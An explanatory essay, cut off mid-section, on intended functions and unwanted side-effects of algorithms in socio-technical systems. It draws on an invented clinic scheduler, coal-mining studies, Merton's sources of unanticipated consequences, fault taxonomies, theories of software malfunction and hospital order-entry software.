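# Intended functions and unwanted side-effects of algorithms in socio-technical systems

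## Algorithms, purposes and socio-technical systems

An algorithm is a defined procedure, written by hand or learned from data, that turns inputs into an output or an action. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the software that sets a clinic's timetable. Once people work with an algorithm, its effects also depend on what staff do with the output, which rules they must follow, and how the people affected respond. Researchers call this arrangement a socio-technical system, meaning people, organisations, rules and technology that work together towards some purpose, studied as one system. An algorithm in such a system can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm. Explaining how requires asking what the algorithm was for, and its purpose can be described in more than one way.

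### Three meanings of "purpose"

People use the word "purpose" for three things. The first is the intended function, which is the effect that those who commission or design the algorithm want its use to bring about. The second is the specification, a written or coded statement of what the algorithm must do, which may misstate the intended function. The third is the quantity that the running code computes or maximises from the data it has, which may differ from both the intended function and the specification.

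Take an invented clinic with twenty ten-minute slots each morning. Twelve go to patients who miss one appointment in ten. The other eight go to patients who miss four in ten, mostly because they are poor and depend on two buses or on shifts that change at a day's notice. On an average morning 4.4 slots stand empty (12 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.4) while other patients wait weeks for an appointment. The director buys a scheduler so that people will see a doctor sooner. That is the sponsor's goal. The staff then write the specification: leave as few slots empty as possible, and put more than one patient in a slot only if each has at least a 30 per cent chance of missing it. The code estimates each patient's chance of missing, $p_i$, from past attendance, and looks for the timetable with the lowest expected number of empty slots:

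$$E=\sum_{s}\prod_{i\in s}p_i$$

The product runs over everyone booked into slot *s*, because the slot stays empty only if all of them miss it. The formula assumes that they miss it independently of each other.

The scheduler puts two of the poorer patients into each of the eight slots. This timetable satisfies the specification and reduces *E* from 4.4 to about 2.5. The doctors see 20.4 patients on an average morning instead of 15.6, but they stay half an hour late. When both patients in a slot turn up, the receptionist sends the later arrival to the end of the morning. A poorer patient who keeps an appointment has a 60 per cent chance of finding the other one there, and so a 30 per cent chance of being the one who waits. That wait averages more than an hour and a half if the doubled slots are spread evenly across the morning, and nobody else waits if the doctors keep to time.

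The long wait is a side-effect, meaning an effect of using the algorithm that is not part of its intended function, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Whether it is also a fault is a separate question. *E* does not include waiting time, so better arithmetic would not have removed the wait. The wait results from the rule at the desk as well as the code. With a different rule, the same timetable would have spread the delay over everybody.

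A smaller gap lies between the specification and the code. Suppose the receptionist marks as absent anyone who is ten minutes late. The staff asked for the chance that a patient will miss the slot, but the code estimates the chance that a receptionist will mark the patient absent. The mark is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters. Empty slots are also a proxy, for access to a doctor. A proxy works well enough while it is correlated with what it stands for, but the scheduler's own success can weaken that correlation.

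Suppose some of the patients who waited until noon then stop keeping their appointments, and the poorer group's no-show rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The new absences enter the records, the estimates rise, and *E* goes back up to 3.2. Since the specification doesn't limit how many people may share a slot, the code can reduce *E* again by adding a third patient to each of the eight shared slots. A poorer patient who turns up then has about a 42 per cent chance of losing the slot to someone else. A director who tracks only the number of empty slots will miss this harm and think the scheduler is adapting well. The scheduler is in a feedback loop, in which an algorithm's outputs change the data or behaviour it later responds to.

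### The coal mines

The practice of looking for unwanted side-effects in the whole socio-technical system, and not just in the machine, comes from research on British coal mining. In 1951, Eric Trist, a social scientist, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of mechanised work in the mines. Both were at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body.

Coal-mining machinery was meant to raise output. Before it was introduced, small groups of miners were responsible for the entire job of getting coal. The mechanised "longwall" method put a large team on one long coal face and split the job over three shifts. Some men undercut the coal by machine, others shovelled it onto a conveyor, and others moved the conveyor forward. Each man had one task, and supervisors coordinated the work. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) reports that productivity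 in the newly nationalised industry lagged behind mechanisation, men left in large numbers for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. *Humanizing work in the digital age* (Guest, Knox and Warhurst, 2022) likewise describes a longwall system that was not delivering the productivity gains its owners expected.

The two researchers had been excited by an exception in the Haighmoor seam, at Bamforth's old colliery in South Yorkshire, where miners had brought back self-governing groups at a higher level of mechanisation. The miners swapped roles and shifts among themselves with little supervision, and Trist recalled high output and low absence. The regional coal board objected to any mention of this in print because it feared raising expectations among other miners. So the 1951 paper, based on observation and interviews, described the problems with conventional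 longwall working but left out the best evidence that an alternative was possible.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, later provided measurements from Durham. It compared two longwall panels at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men shared one pay packet equally and rotated tasks and shifts using their own system.

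| | Conventional panel | Self-regulating panel |
|---|---|---|
| Absence (% of possible shifts) | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Coal per man per shift (tons) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as % of the face's estimated potential | 78 | 95 |
| Weeks before the first lost production cycle | 12 | 65 |

Raw tonnage overstates the self-regulating team's advantage because that team had a thicker band of coal to work. The percentages of potential adjust for this and for the conventional panel's poorer haulage. Without the haulage adjustment, the conventional panel's figure falls to 67. The comparison covers only one pair of coal faces. Trist and colleagues took it as good evidence for the direction of the difference but not its size, and they expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst self-regulating ones. Pay and teamwork also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

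A price list that turns measured work into wages is an algorithm in the broad sense. The conventional panel's list had 170 items. Cuttermen earned by the yard and did not mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the men who moved the conveyor. Yards and tons were proxies for a finished cycle of production, and each group pursued its own proxy. About a quarter of all working time at the coal face went on extra work that one group had made for another, and nobody objected because that work was also paid. On the self-regulating panel, the list had seven items and such work almost disappeared.

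Here too, delays fed back into more delays. When the faces fell behind, managers moved men from maintenance to help, but neglecting the haulage caused more stoppages, which put the faces further behind. Yet the manager of the conventional pit had recommended the seam to the researchers as a very normal one. Its level of output had come to look natural over the years.

### Joint optimisation

Trist concluded that people and machines are both essential parts of a work organisation. Output and job satisfaction both depend on how well the two fit each other. Engineers had usually designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require. They disregarded the harm to workers, assuming that better conditions or friendlier management could make up for it afterwards.

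The alternative, joint optimisation, is to design the social and technical systems together and give them equal weight wherever possible. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) places the technology and its associated work structure in the technical system, and teams, coordination, control and the responsibility that managers delegate in the social system. Designers consider the two together because the best setting for one may be a poor setting for the pair. At the clinic, joint optimisation would mean choosing the overbooking rule and the desk rule at the same time, with receptionists taking part.

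The principle is only loosely one of optimisation, since it specifies no function to maximise and no rate of exchange between tons of coal and days of sickness. Mumford grants that people have interpreted it in many ways. Guest and colleagues cite a 1982 review of 134 American projects, of which 53 per cent involved self-governing groups and only 16 per cent involved any technical change, so in practice the reformers mostly rearranged people around equipment that they took as given. Dutch researchers later called the split between social and technical systems artificial. The clinic example partly supports this view, since it is hard to say whether a 30 per cent threshold is social or technical.

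A further limit, which matters more for algorithms, is that employees are not the only people a system affects. Mumford, who applied these ideas to office computer systems from the 1960s on, wanted employees to define the human needs that a design should serve. That made sense in the mines, where the longwall method hurt the miners who used it. But the clinic's poorer patients are not employees, and a scheduler that suited every doctor and receptionist could keep sending them to the end of the morning.

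### Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences

Fifteen years before the coal paper, the American sociologist Robert Merton asked more generally why deliberate actions have results that nobody anticipated. His 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, was about people and institutions, but the five sources it gives for such results apply to software with little adjustment. The examples here are invented.

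The most obvious source of unwanted side-effects is ignorance. A navigation app sends cars down a side street while children are walking home from school because its makers have data on traffic speeds but not on the routes children take. Merton did not treat all ignorance as negligence. Some knowledge takes more effort to get than it is worth, and people often have to act before they can learn more.

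Error means that people do have a belief about what will happen, but it is wrong. Merton was most interested in errors that come from habit, where people assume that what worked before will work again. For example, a bank might tune a fraud filter on card purchases in one country, then use it in another where families buy a month's food at once, and the filter would block ordinary shoppers.

Merton's next source of unanticipated consequences is the "imperious immediacy of interest", where someone wants the immediate result so badly that they do not consider other effects. For example, a delivery firm with a Christmas backlog removes the rest breaks from its route planner. The parcels arrive, but in January a fifth of the drivers resign, which everyone at the firm knew enough to predict.

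Basic values can have the same effect, because people who feel that a principle obliges them to act may regard the consequences as irrelevant. For example, a school authority that believes in treating all children alike might refuse to collect information about home circumstances for its admissions software. The software might then give places to the children with private tutors, and nobody could check for this pattern without the data.

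Lastly, a prediction can change what it predicts. If an app forecasts that a beach will be quiet on Sunday, so many users may go that the car park is full by noon. Merton was discussing public predictions about society, such as Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers, which helped to spur labour organising that made it less likely to come true. When an algorithm uses data from the crowded car park to make the next week's forecast, the effect becomes a feedback loop.

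### Unintended and unforeseen

Merton warned against reading his term "unanticipated" as "undesirable", since an unanticipated effect can be welcome. The term also differs from "unintended". An effect is unanticipated if nobody expected it, and unintended if producing it was not part of the aim. People use the words interchangeably because many effects are both, but a designer can foresee an effect, not want it, and go ahead anyway.

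The clinic's director might have worked out the 30 per cent figure in advance and signed the contract anyway, reasoning that nearly five more patients a morning would see a doctor. The long waits would then be unintended but foreseen. They would be just as long, but the patients would have a different complaint. A director who did not know about the waits can say so in answer to a charge of carelessness, while one who knew and accepted them has to defend the trade-off itself. The delivery firm and the school authority fall between these two cases, because they could have foreseen the result but did not look. Some later critics of the phrase "unintended consequences" object that it lets all these people use the same excuse.

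In 1949 the coal industry's managers could reasonably say that they had not expected mechanisation to produce so much absence and so little extra coal. In 1958 the Tavistock researchers sent the National Coal Board their Durham results, which, by Trist's account, the Board did not dispute. It was busy closing pits and negotiating a national pay agreement, and wanted nothing that might upset the union. The union was also unenthusiastic because, as Mumford explains in *Socio-Technical Design*, group working conflicted with wage bargaining based on the traditional jobs. Conventional longwall working continued, although the Board now had evidence of its drawbacks.

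## What counts as a fault when people and software work together

If we call the long wait at the invented clinic a fault, we imply that something or someone fell short of a standard. Engineers, theorists of work and philosophers have proposed different standards, and the same wait can meet one standard but not another.

### The chain from fault to failure

The most exact vocabulary comes from computer engineering. The usual source is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which builds on committee work that began in 1980. It defines a system's function as what people intend the system to do. The system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user can be a person or another system. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service.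 An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the program that keeps the clinic's records treats a blank attendance box as an absence. That is a fault in the code, and it stays dormant as long as receptionists fill in every box. If a receptionist leaves the box blank for a patient who attended, the fault becomes active and puts an error, a false absence, into the patient's record. The error may never matter, because the patient may move away or somebody may correct the record. But if the scheduler reads the record first, the records program has failed, because it has delivered wrong information.

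For the scheduler, this failure is an external fault. It makes the scheduler's estimate of the patient's chance of missing an appointment too high (an error), so the scheduler books a second patient into the slot (a failure). The clinic contains both programs, so for the clinic the double booking is a fault in one of its parts. If both patients turn up and one goes home untreated, the clinic has failed too. Avižienis and colleagues give the general rule that when a component fails, it causes a fault in the system that contains it and an external fault in any other system that relies on it. One investigator can therefore call the double booking a fault and another call it a failure only because they draw the system's boundary in different places.

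The original scheduler had accurate records and did what the staff had specified, but it could still have failed. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against a system's function, not the written description of it. A service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. The fault is then in the specification, and people may notice it only when they see the consequences. Whether the clinic's specification has such a fault depends on what the director wanted. "People will see a doctor sooner" is true of the average patient, who now waits fewer weeks for an appointment, but it doesn't settle whether an hour and a half in the waiting room counts against the system.

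The taxonomy also covers the director who foresaw the wait and signed the contract anyway. It sorts faults by eight two-way criteria, which give 31 likely combinations, and one criterion is whether the fault was deliberate. Deliberate faults without malice usually come from trade-offs made to save money or keep performance acceptable, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. A failure is inconsistent when some users see correct service and others don't. The clinic's doctors and its more reliable patients would see correct service on the same morning that a poorer patient sees none until noon.

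A specification can also be faulty because its requirements are too strict. The US project to replace the country's air traffic control systems, which wasted 1.5 billion dollars, at first allowed at most three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues treat an unjustifiably high requirement as a fault because it raises costs and can cause the whole development to fail.

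Other engineers use the same three words differently. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) warns that their meanings vary between standards and fields. Khlaaf follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which the error comes before the fault.

| Term | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, as Khlaaf gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Part of the system's state that may lead to a failure | A wrong state, or a human action that produces an incorrect result |
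| Fault | Judged or supposed cause of an error | Manifestation of an error in software |
| Failure | Departure of the service from correct service | Loss of the ability to perform a required function, or inability to perform within specified limits |

By the definition on the right, the programmer's slip over the blank box is an error. Avižienis and colleagues would class the slip as a fault, because it is a cause, and keep "error" for the false absence in the record. The difference in the last row matters more, because someone who looks only at "specified limits" will not count a harm as a failure if nobody thought to specify it. The remaining sections use the terms as Avižienis and colleagues do.

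### Cause, blame and judgement

People who ask "Whose fault was it?" are often asking about blame, even when they seem to be asking about causes. Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury distinguish cause from blame in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on dependable systems. A train driver who passes a red signal and causes a crash is at fault in the causal sense, but the blame may still lie with the train company, perhaps because it failed to train the driver properly.

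They match this with two kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility is an obligation to bring something about, prevent it or keep it as it is. Consequential responsibility is being answerable for whether it happened. A government minister can be answerable for a department's mistake without having known about it. People can delegate causal responsibility but not normally consequential responsibility, and they stay responsible for the decision to delegate. At the clinic, the receptionist has causal responsibility for the queue, and the director would have to answer for it.

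Only causal responsibility fits into the engineers' chain. The person who answers for a failure may have done nothing that helped cause it, so tracing errors through the system may never lead to that person. Dobson and colleagues also object to the phrase "computer error". If "the computer" includes the people who specified, designed and bought the system and supplied its data, then blaming the computer only places the fault somewhere among all of these, without any attempt to find out where.

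Dobson and colleagues' largest change is to the idea of failure. They conclude that failure in a human setting is a kind of judgement rather than a kind of behaviour. Engineers assume that a computer has an unambiguous specification of correct behaviour, and that all competent observers will agree on whether the computer has departed from it. Neither assumption is safe for human work, because a specification may be missing or too vague to guide anyone, and different judges may legitimately disagree about whether somebody has failed at a task.

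Dobson and colleagues draw this contrast with computing too sharply. Avižienis and colleagues, writing mainly about computers, had already called failures "subjective and disputable". The real difference is that Avižienis and colleagues assume the system has a function, which the specification may describe wrongly, whereas Dobson and colleagues think the goal itself can change. Staff revise their goals as events unfold. A politician who fought for a new system's funding needs people to judge it a success, even if that means changing the criteria. In such a case, checking the original contract won't settle whether the system failed.

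Some judgements are still better than others. The clinic's director and its patients can disagree about whether the scheduler failed and still agree on how many people waited, for how long and which ones. If nobody recorded those facts, they cannot begin the argument properly, which is one practical reason for deciding in advance who will be answerable. Dobson and colleagues note that people who are answerable have to protect themselves, which creates requirements, such as audit trails, that a list of the system's functions would not suggest.

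### Variance

Some of the evidence for this view comes from hospitals. In one that Dobson and colleagues describe, consultants prescribed each cancer patient's chemotherapy drugs, but they were busy and often forgot to place the order. Without the drugs, staff had to cancel the session, which distressed patients who were already very ill. So the day before each session, a nurse checked whether the drugs had been ordered. If they hadn't, the nurse placed an unsigned order, and the pharmacy staff, who knew about the arrangement, swapped it for a signed prescription when the consultant became available.

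Software that accepted orders only from consultants would follow the official rule but make this repair much harder. Its designers would have assumed that the person responsible for a prescription also writes it. Dobson and colleagues found this assumption, or a similar one, at every site they studied.

Socio-technical designers call the forgotten order a variance, which Mumford defines, following a 1976 paper by Albert Cherns of the Tavistock Institute, as a deviation from expected norms and standards. Cherns's rule is that if people cannot eliminate a variance, they should control it as close as possible to where it starts. The group that experiences the problem should solve it, rather than a separate group such as supervisors. This rule is supported by another of his principles, that information should go first to the place where people need it to act. The nurse's check satisfies both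 because it reveals the missing order a day early to someone who can do something about it.

A variance need not be a failure. The forgotten order is a variance even if the nurse catches it and no patient loses a session, so looking for variances can reveal trouble before it does harm. But what counts as a variance depends on what people expect. Nobody will report low output as a deviation once it looks normal, as it did in the conventional coal mine. Similarly, if the clinic's staff come to expect poorer patients to wait until noon, the wait will no longer be a variance.

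Control near the source also has drawbacks. Dobson and colleagues heard from a colleague about hospital software that did not let a ward sister reserve a bed for a patient due later in the day. The sister could get round this by not recording that a bed had become vacant, which kept the bed for the patient but made the hospital's count of vacant beds wrong. The unsigned chemotherapy order is similar, since a signature is partly meant to protect patients from the wrong drug. Cherns's rule also assumes a work group with some authority, but the people who experience the clinic's variance are patients, who have no say over the timetable.

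### Accidents without broken parts

A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

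Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, uses this case to show that an accident can happen when every component works as specified. More reliable components would not have prevented it. This is compatible with Avižienis and colleagues' chain, since they could describe the accident as a specification fault. Leveson objects to how investigators use causal chains in general. They work backwards from the loss, and since any event has earlier causes, the "root cause" is wherever they choose to stop. If they are looking for someone to blame, they tend to stop when they reach a person.

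Leveson illustrates this with the American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had asked for clearance to approach by a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them typed "R" into the navigation computer, which selected another beacon, Romeo, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot typed "R" after that request. One is that the captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot. Others are that the printed chart labelled Rozo with an R, that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate labels, and that no worldwide standard governed the companies that supplied the navigation data. Each explanation is enough to account for what happened, so the choice of only one may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

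She instead treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents happen when a system does not enforce the constraints that keep its behaviour safe. At the chemical plant, the missing constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does, so the software should always have opened the water valve before the catalyst valve. A controller, which may be a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process works and a way to find out its current state.

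Any of these can be inadequate. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that a valve had moved when it had not. The signal was a proxy that showed only that power had reached the valve, so the operators' model of the plant was wrong for as long as they trusted it.

Leveson applies the same scheme to the organisations above the machine. Managers, regulators and legislatures each impose constraints on the level below and depend on reports from it. The clinic's director has a goal and the power to change the timetable, but receives reports only on empty slots, so the director's model of the clinic leaves out waiting times. No constraint limits how long a patient may wait. This account explains why the harm could grow for months without anyone in charge correcting it, which the definition of a fault does not explain.

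On this view, safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test how reliably a valve meets its specification, but cannot call it safe without knowing which plant it will go into. Khlaaf applies this view to AI, criticising developers for treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. In her example, a driverless car must move into the correct lane before a turn, which is a requirement about what the car should achieve. A safety requirement derived from it is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The car industry now has a separate standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

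Leveson hoped that the control model would make explanations of accidents less subjective. It does so in one respect, because an investigator who has to examine every level of control can't just pick a favourite cause. But somebody still has to choose the constraints. The clinic could require that no patient wait more than half an hour, or that no doctor stay late, and that choice determines which loss counts as an accident. It is also easy to say after any accident that control was inadequate, so the model is more useful when engineers write down the constraints beforehand.

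A recent attempt to measure how well people and technology fit together meets the same difficulty. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) reviews formulas for the risk of safety-critical systems in which AI assists human operators. The usual formula lists possible accidents with their likelihoods and consequences. None of the formulas reviewed has a term for the interaction of people, organisation and technology. The paper's example is an AI system that warns the control room if gas is about to reach a flammable concentration while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. If engineers add a program to monitor the AI, the usual formula will typically show less risk, whether or not the operators know how to respond to that program. The paper proposes adjusting the risk by a factor between 0 and 2, where anything above 1 means that the AI, the operators and the organisation fit together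 badly. Assessors would have to estimate the factor partly by qualitative judgement, so two of them could disagree on whether the same control room makes the AI safer or more dangerous.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Leveson remarks that software is a design without a physical machine and asks what it would mean for a design to fail. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) give a philosophical answer in *On malfunctioning software*. They start from ordinary objects and a definition of function as the positive effect that using a thing should bring about.

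They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. One is dysfunction, in which a thing performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one may justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks. But a cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same model miss as often. Similarly, if a whole model of pen writes badly, the model has a bad design, but the individual pens work as well as anyone can expect.

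A misfunction is different, because the thing does its job. Their example is a film camera whose maker recalled it because it could overheat. It took perfectly good pictures and might burn the photographer. An individual item misfunctions if it has a harmful side-effect that normal items of its type do not have, and the reason is usually a dysfunction in one of its parts. A water heater may heat water well and leak carbon monoxide because of a bad seal. But a whole type can also misfunction, and for this Floridi and colleagues set three conditions:

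1. Using items of the type typically produces some specific side-effect.
2. Because of that side-effect, one has reason not to use them.
3. There are, in principle, other comparable types with the same function that do not produce it.

A gas oven that scorched kitchen floors satisfies all three. It cooked food as it should, and none of its parts had broken. The manufacturer had not installed an adequate heat shield underneath, so every oven of that model could damage the floor. Other ovens cook just as well without scorching the floor.

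A petrol car satisfies the first two conditions. It pollutes whenever someone drives it, and the pollution is a reason not to drive. But engines that burn fuel cannot avoid polluting, so the car meets the third condition, avoidability, only if there is a comparable vehicle that does not pollute. Otherwise, the pollution is a regrettable side-effect and not a misfunction.

Floridi and colleagues arrived at this test after rejecting a simpler one. The philosopher Maarten Franssen had defined a malfunctioning thing as one whose features give people a reason not to use it for its purpose. This definition is too broad, because it would count pollution as a malfunction. Requiring a decisive reason would make it too narrow, because a car with a horrible squeal may still be worth driving, yet most people would say that something is wrong with it. Like the oven's scorching, the squeal is not necessary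 for the job.

### "Without harm"

Floridi and colleagues treat "without burning the photographer" as a constraint on how the camera should perform its function of taking pictures, and not as part of that function. One could object that it is part of the function, in which case the overheating camera is bad at its function and misfunction is just a kind of dysfunction. They reply that a description of the function could then never be complete, because the camera must also not smoke, smell, make distracting noises, interfere with other appliances, and so on.

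This reply is weaker than it looks, because the list of constraints is just as endless. People can also still write a few particular harms into the function and leave out the rest, which is sometimes clearly right. A smoke alarm exists to prevent harm, so warning people about fires is part of its function rather than a constraint on it.

A better reason for keeping the two apart is that it lets us ask whether anyone could have done better. If the function of a car were to carry people without polluting, every petrol car ever built would have been a failed design, including those built when there was no alternative. If cleanliness is instead a constraint, engineers can satisfy it to a greater or lesser degree and weigh it against other things. But calling a harm a breach of a constraint can make it sound secondary. The clinic's director could say that the scheduler's function is to fill slots,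 and that fairness to poorer patients is a constraint it meets as far as possible. The patients could say that the function of a clinic's timetable is to give fair access to a doctor, and distinguishing functions from constraints doesn't settle who is right.

Avoidability raises a similar problem. The formal condition requires a comparable design "in principle", but Floridi and colleagues explain it as requiring an alternative that is available without extraordinary effort and comparable in utility. These are very different tests, since a car that does not pollute was possible in principle long before anyone could conveniently refuel one. Floridi and colleagues apply the practical test to cars and say that people will probably accept pollution as unavoidable while a new fuel network would take significant effort to build. In 2014 they expected this to change as cleaner vehicles became widely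 available at comparable cost. A petrol car could then come to count as misfunctioning even though the car itself had not changed.

Whether something counts as a fault also depends on what it is compared with. Floridi and colleagues grant that ordinary cars misfunction when compared with all means of transport, not only with other cars. In the clinic's case, the choice of comparison decides whether there is a fault. Suppose a rival scheduler takes the same 28 patients, pairs eight of the poorer ones with eight of the more reliable ones, and gives the other twelve a slot each. The doctors still see 20.4 patients on an average morning, and the effects on everyone are as follows.

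| | Original timetable | Rival timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a poorer patient who turns up goes to the end of the morning | 30% | 22.5% |
| Chance that a more reliable patient who turns up does | 0% | 20% |
| Average time by which the doctors finish late | 29 minutes | 43 minutes |

The alternative timetable removes most of the unfairness but takes up 15 more minutes of the doctors' time each day, so whether its utility is comparable depends on whose utility we mean. It also breaks the staff's own 30 per cent rule for shared slots. If we compare only timetables that meet the specification, we will conclude that the original was unavoidable. We will also overlook the rule at the desk if we compare only schedulers.

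The second condition, that one has reason not to use the thing, is also difficult to apply. The person who uses the oven usually owns the floor, so the harm falls on the user. The director who uses the scheduler does not wait until noon, and has a reason to stop using it only if other people's waiting counts as one. The camera and the oven also had outside judges, since both examples come from recall notices on the website of the American consumer product safety agency. Floridi and colleagues do not say who would judge other systems. At a clinic, it would by default be the vendor and the director, who gain from the full slots.

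### Whether software can malfunction at all

Floridi and colleagues conclude from these definitions that software cannot dysfunction. Here the type is a program and the items are its copies. All copies carry out the same instructions, so none can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. Every copy will add correctly, so none falls short of the design, even though the design isn't what the programmer wanted. If the code is correct but the program that translates it for the machine introduces a mistake, the translating program is to blame, and the same argument applies to it.

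A single copy of a program also cannot misfunction. An update to the online game EVE Online once included a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needed to start up. Several thousand computers then failed to start. This was a harmful side-effect, but every copy of the update had the same defect, so there was no normal copy to compare it with.

Floridi and colleagues argue that a program, considered as a type, can misfunction only in a loose sense, because the trouble always comes from a mistake in the design or the specification. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever the user types in a left-to-right language, then switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text. That version misfunctions if another word processor with the same functions does not do this.

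Other writers support parts of this. Khlaaf notes that hardware components break at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic, so only a change to the design or some similar factor will remove the cause. Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, argues that a programmer's mistake cannot make a computing mechanism in good physical order miscompute, because the mechanism is correctly carrying out a computation that the programmer did not want.

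de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument needs two assumptions. One, which they call self-containedness, is that a piece of software is a complete unit in itself. The other, complete control, is that the engineer uses this unit to determine everything the machine does. They find neither assumption tenable in current practice. Software is now too complex for any technique to locate every fault in it reliably, and many people and processes come between writing a program and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. A short note about the paper, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), draws the consequence that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

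Software that learns makes the dispute easier to see. Suppose the vendor installs the same scheduler in two towns. In one, patients keep attending as before. In the other, long waits set off the feedback loop, and the scheduler starts to put three patients in a slot. The hardware is sound in both places. If the two copies count as different programs because they now contain different estimates, then each program has only one copy, and "what one may expect of its type" no longer means anything. Another explanation is that both copies follow the same design for learning, and that this design is at fault. That is reasonable here, because the designers should have limited the number of patients in a slot. It is less convincing when the difference between the towns comes from a bus timetable or a receptionist's habits, because "design error" then covers everything the designers did not foresee.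 The claim that software cannot dysfunction holds for a fixed program considered on its own, but few of the programs that make decisions about people fit that description.

The disagreement also affects who is blamed. Floridi and colleagues write that for typical software malfunctions only the designer "can be deemed responsible". De Haas and Houkes point out that this gives software engineers broader responsibilities than the makers of other things. In the terms of Dobson and colleagues, the argument moves from a claim about what caused a fault to a claim about who must answer for it. The clinic's vendor may have caused the triple bookings, but the director, who chose to watch only the empty slots, might be the one who has to answer for them.

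Mittelstadt and colleagues, who included Floridi, brought these ideas into the debate about algorithms in *The ethics of algorithms* (2016). They proposed that one can think of an unethical algorithm as malfunctioning software, and used the same distinction between failing to operate as intended and having unintended side-effects. They cautioned that a machine learning algorithm can behave correctly and still produce errors, harmful actions or feedback loops. To tell a misfunction from an ordinary side-effect, they asked whether existing comparable algorithms achieve the same thing without the harm.

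That test is stricter than the one in the original definition. Floridi and colleagues considered a world with only one word processor, and answered that one could still compare it with a possible program that met the same requirements. If the comparison must be with an existing algorithm, the first algorithm of its kind cannot misfunction until somebody builds a better one, however much harm it does.

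## Hospital ordering software and patient deaths

The test of avoidability requires a comparable design that does the same job without the harm. In the 2000s, several American children's hospitals bought ordering software from the same vendor, Cerner, and installed it in different ways, which made such a comparison possible. In Pittsburgh, the death rate among children transferred from other hospitals more than doubled. In Seattle, intensive care deaths did not rise, and at Stanford deaths fell.

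### What the software was for

Computerised physician order entry, or CPOE, replaces the paper sheet on which a doctor orders drugs, tests and scans. The doctor picks the patient, the drug, the dose and the times on a screen, and the order goes straight to the pharmacy, so nobody has to decipher handwriting. Many systems also check each order against a set of rules. One rule might show a warning when a doctor orders a kind of penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Other rules compare the dose with a normal range, or check for a second drug that reacts badly with the first. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the warning.

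Hospital ordering software was intended to prevent prescribing errors. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. According to the California HealthCare Foundation's *A Primer on Physician Order Entry* (2017), the health care industry then turned to computerized physician order entry (CPOE) as an important and underused way to make patients safer.

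Early evidence favoured computerized physician order entry (CPOE). Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, cite studies in which it cut errors by 17 to 81 per cent. But researchers had mostly shown a drop in potentially harmful errors, and hardly any had shown that fewer patients were harmed. The number of errors is only a proxy for the number of injuries, and it can fall while injuries stay the same. *Effect of computer order entry on prevention of serious medication errors* reports that after a general hospital installed CPOE, serious errors that nobody caught in time fell by 7 per cent among its child patients, while injuries did not change. With only 23 injuries in 627 admissions, though, the researchers could easily have missed a small improvement.

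### Twenty-two kinds of error

Koppel and colleagues studied a 750-bed teaching hospital that had used a CPOE system called TDS since 1997. They interviewed staff, ran five discussion groups and followed doctors and nurses at work. They started with general questions about stress and prescribing errors, and did not expect the software to come up as a cause. When it did, they added questions about it to a survey. The 261 junior doctors who completed the survey were 88 per cent of those who regularly ordered drugs on the system.

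Researchers identified 22 ways in which hospital ordering software made errors more likely. Ten came from information that the hospital's computer and paper systems did not share, and the other twelve came from software rules that did not match how people worked.

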